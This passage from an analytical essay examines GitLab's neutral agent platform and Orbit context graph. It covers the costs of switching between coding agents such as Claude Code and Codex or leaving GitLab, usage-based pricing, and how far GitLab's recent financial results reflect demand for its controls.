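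A smaller company can combine the two approaches by buying code hosting and pipelines and writing its own rules, skills and evaluation tasks as ordinary files. GitLab also has an open-source core, which its *Design your governed software factory* describes as the foundation for the rest of the platform. The smaller company could run that core on its own servers, but it would still have to buy or build the more advanced controls.

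### Labs and code hosts compete for the same work

Companies that make coding agents are expanding into tools that check code. Anthropic offers code review and security scanning with Claude. In October 2025, OpenAI announced Aardvark, an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. That December, Cursor, which already had a code reviewer called Bugbot, agreed to buy Graphite, a company that makes code review tools.

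Code hosts are adding other companies' agents. GitHub announced Agent HQ in October 2025 as a place where customers could run and manage agents from suppliers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. GitLab calls itself the only platform that is neutral about both clouds and models. Microsoft owns GitHub and also has a cloud business, so GitHub is less independent of cloud providers than GitLab is. But a customer who mainly wants a choice of agents has at least these two options.

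These companies also depend on one another. GitLab's security agents can use Anthropic's Claude Mythos to look for logic flaws in a customer's application, so Anthropic is both a supplier and a competitor. If Anthropic raised its prices or improved its own scanner, GitLab would need another model that was good enough, and its customers might too.

### Switching from Claude Code to Codex

Suppose the shop has used Claude Code for a year, keeps its code in GitLab, and now wants to use Codex instead.

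| Asset | What moves | What the shop must rewrite | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | The text | Corrections for Claude's particular habits | Very little |
| Skills | The instructions | The packaging, and steps that name Claude's tools | Confidence that the agent loads each skill at the right time |
| Hooks | Most of each script | The settings, and rules that ask a person | Decisions that Codex doesn't support |
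| Evaluation tasks | The requests and most of the checks | The command that starts the agent | Very little |
| Audit logs | Whatever the shop has exported | Searches built for Claude Code's format | Entries it never exported |
| Context graph | Nothing has to move, because it is in GitLab | The connection to the agent | Nothing |

GitLab's *Agentic coding is only as good as its context* (2026) gives some reason to expect the instruction files to carry over. It describes two tutorials, one using Claude Code to fix a crash in sensor software and the other using Codex to fix a message-filtering bug. In both, the agent worked first from the repository alone, then with the issue, and finally inside the merge request. Both also used an `AGENTS.md` file for the project's rules (GitLab, 2026). But the bugs and programming languages were different, so the tutorials don't test whether one file works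 equally well for both agents. The shop's file probably also contains corrections for mistakes that Claude made repeatedly. Codex may not need those corrections, and will make mistakes of its own.

The evaluation tasks are what the shop needs most during the switch, because it can run them on both agents before committing. But if the tasks came from past failures, they mainly cover things Claude got wrong, and Codex may have different weaknesses. Scores also depend on luck. If two agents each have a 90% chance of passing any task, their scores on 50 tasks, with one attempt at each, would differ by at least ten percentage points about 13% of the time. The shop should run each task more than once and have people review a sample of Codex's real work.

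GitLab can record what an agent does on its platform, but its audit logs may not show which files Claude Code read on a developer's laptop. If only Claude Code recorded that, the shop needs to export those records before closing the account. Even with a complete export, the shop can't rerun an old task once Anthropic has retired the model, so an investigator could see what the agent did but couldn't check whether it would do the same again.

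A neutral layer helps most with the context graph. GitLab says Codex can also query Orbit, so the shop can connect Codex to the graph that Claude Code used.

A company that switches AI models best retains the lessons it has turned into checks. GitLab gives the example of a security company that served many customers from one system. During testing, the company found that one customer could reach another's data, even though AI agents had been reviewing every change. It then wrote a policy for keeping customers' data separate and had the agents check each change against it. A new model can use the same policy, but the company would still have to test how well the model applies it.

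### Leaving GitLab

Now suppose the shop is happy with Claude Code but wants to move from GitLab to another code host.

| Asset | What moves | What the shop must rewrite | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and its history | Everything | Addresses that point to GitLab | Nothing |
| Instruction files, skills, hooks and evaluation tasks | Everything kept in the repository | Commands that use GitLab | Very little |
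| Pipeline | The tests and scripts | The configuration that runs them | Features the new host lacks |
| Policies and permissions | The written rules | The settings that enforce them | Confidence in the controls until the shop has tested them again |
| Agents built in GitLab | Their instructions | Their triggers, permissions and workflows | GitLab's ready-made tools |
| Issues, reviews and audit logs | Exported copies | The links between them | Details the export leaves out |
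| Context graph | The information the shop can export | The whole graph, in another product | Orbit's live links and saved queries |

Code is easier to export than the records around it, because a full copy of a Git repository contains the code's history. GitLab's questions on sovereignty advise customers to ask how they would export their projects and history, and warn that exports are often complex, poorly structured or even deliberately obscured. GitLab tells customers to ask it the same questions, but doesn't describe what its own exports contain.

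Orbit would be especially hard to replace because its value lies in the links between records, and it takes its access rules from the groups and roles a customer has set up in GitLab. The shop doesn't have to maintain a second set of permissions while it stays with GitLab, but it would have to recreate those permissions if it left. GitLab also offers Orbit as a separate product with open interfaces for outside tools, so the shop might be able to keep using Orbit, but it would then remain a GitLab customer.

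When the shop builds agents on GitLab's platform, an administrator can give them a different model by changing a setting, but their workflows still run on GitLab. Unless the shop can also run the agents elsewhere, they don't fully meet Staples's own standard that agents should belong to the organisation.

A company that runs GitLab on its own servers could also keep the old installation as a read-only archive, which would preserve the links between records. But someone would have to keep installing security updates, and GitLab has published hundreds of vulnerabilities this year.

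No export contains everything a team knows. In the passage Willison quoted in July, Ronacher says a team's shared understanding of its software lies partly in conversations, arguments and the experience of explaining changes. A company that changes suppliers keeps that understanding as long as it keeps its people. If agents take over more of those exchanges, more of the explanation will exist only in records of prompts and reviews, and the format of those records will matter more.

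Whether the neutral layer is worth buying therefore depends on how often a company changes agents. In an invented example, changing agents might take 40 working days when the controls are inside the agent and 15 when they are in GitLab. If using Orbit and GitLab's other agent features would add 75 days to an eventual move away from GitLab, the company would have to change agents three times to make up for that extra work. This leaves out the layer's subscription price. A company could estimate its own figures by trying each kind of move with one small project.

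GitLab has a commercial reason not to make it too easy for customers to leave. Its handbook calls context "the moat", a business term for an advantage that protects a company from competitors, and says it builds up over years of a team's work. Context would give GitLab little protection if customers could quickly take all of it to a rival. GitLab could reply that customers will stay because its tools make the best use of their context, even if that context is portable. Offering easy and complete exports would be good evidence for that claim.

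### Act 2 and charging by use

In its "Act 2" letter in May, GitLab made the argument about abundant code and announced job cuts. According to *GitLab CEO sees developer tool bill increasing 100-fold* (2026), GitLab had about 2,500 employees and didn't immediately disclose how many jobs it would cut. It planned to remove up to three layers of management in some functions, reduce the number of countries it operated in by up to 30%, and reorganise research and development into about 60 smaller teams. It also planned to use AI agents in its internal approvals.

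Staples wrote in the letter that monthly spending on developer platforms had risen in a year from tens of dollars per user to hundreds, and was heading for thousands. Earlier in the year, GitLab had begun charging for agents' work by use, and it would now let customers combine this with subscriptions. GitHub was also moving its Copilot assistant towards charging by use. At $2,000 a month per user, a platform for 20 developers would cost the shop $480,000 a year.

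When GitLab charges by use, it can earn more from an agent that retries a task than from one that succeeds at once. It sells ways to limit this extra spending, including Orbit and spending caps, though customers may have to pay more to get them. A customer can set a cap for the whole company, a group or one person, receive warnings at 50% and 80%, and have GitLab pause use at the limit.

Some of the controls also cost extra. On the day Staples published his essay, GitLab announced Secrets Manager as a paid add-on, billed through the same credits that pay for agents. Before relying on a control like that, a company should ask what happens to it when the credits run out.

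### What GitLab's interest does and doesn't show

When GitLab published the letter, Simon Willison welcomed its prediction that cheaper software would increase demand. The prediction matched his own hope, based on the Jevons paradox, the idea that people may use more of a resource in total when it becomes more efficient to use. But he advised readers to be sceptical, because a company that depends on growth in software engineering has a strong incentive to believe that agents will bring that growth. He noted that GitLab's share price had fallen from about $52 to $26 in a year, plausibly because investors feared that agents would shrink its market.

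The share price has since recovered, closing at $53.71 on 2 December, according to AskTraders' *GitLab Shares Jump 12.9% After Raised Outlook*, about twice its level in May. International Business Times put the rise over the full year at about 26%. The company is now under less pressure from investors, but it still has the incentive Willison described.

That incentive is a good reason to check GitLab's figures and look for what the company leaves out, but it doesn't make the argument false. Anthropic, which competes with GitLab for some customers, also says that code is no longer the bottleneck, though it too gains if companies buy more agents. Better support comes from the study by He and colleagues, in which reviewers' workloads rose sharply and AI-written changes took longer to merge.

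Some of GitLab's claims are also easier to check than others. Outsiders can't verify its figure of 45 times fewer retries without the underlying tests, but any customer can test portability by exporting a project. Given its commercial interest, one would expect GitLab to be more precise about changing models than about leaving GitLab. Its published advice reads that way, since it explains which setting changes the model but offers only general guidance on exports.

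### What customers are paying for

GitLab's latest results show that customers are spending more, but they don't clearly show that customers are paying for the trust layer. MarketBeat reports that customers' paid use, projected over a year, rose from $42 million at the end of July to more than $160 million at the end of October. The October figure equals about 14% of GitLab's current quarterly revenue projected over a year. More than 1,800 customers had committed over $135 million to Flex, a purchasing plan that lets them split one commitment between user seats and credits for other products.

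Agents can explain only part of the increase. Paid use of the Duo Agent Platform grew by more than 80% over the quarter. Even if the platform had accounted for all $42 million in July, 80% growth would have brought it to only about $76 million, less than half of the October figure. Some of the rest may have come from customers who moved existing spending to Flex.

The quarter also ended too early to test demand for Orbit, which GitLab had offered as a free beta until two days earlier.

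In October, GitLab reported that its agent features had three times as many active users as a year earlier. But seats still account for most of the growth in recurring revenue, and some of the new seats are for designers and product managers. That fits Staples's prediction that more kinds of employees will make software. Customers buying seats may value GitLab's controls, but they could equally be buying a place to store code and run pipelines.

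Other causes probably contributed. Staples credited a sales team dedicated to new customers and what he called competitive tailwinds. GitLab's finance chief, Jessica Ross, pointed to new customers, expansion and Flex. She also expected growth to slow in the next quarter because some customers had made Flex commitments earlier than expected. Analysts at the bank Mizuho still saw a risk that AI would erode per-seat pricing, and Morgan Stanley's Sanjit Singh warned of competition from "AI natives".

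Ross expects higher prices under GitLab's own renewed agreement with a large cloud company to reduce GitLab's profit margins into the next financial year. The prices rose even though GitLab's software can run on several clouds.
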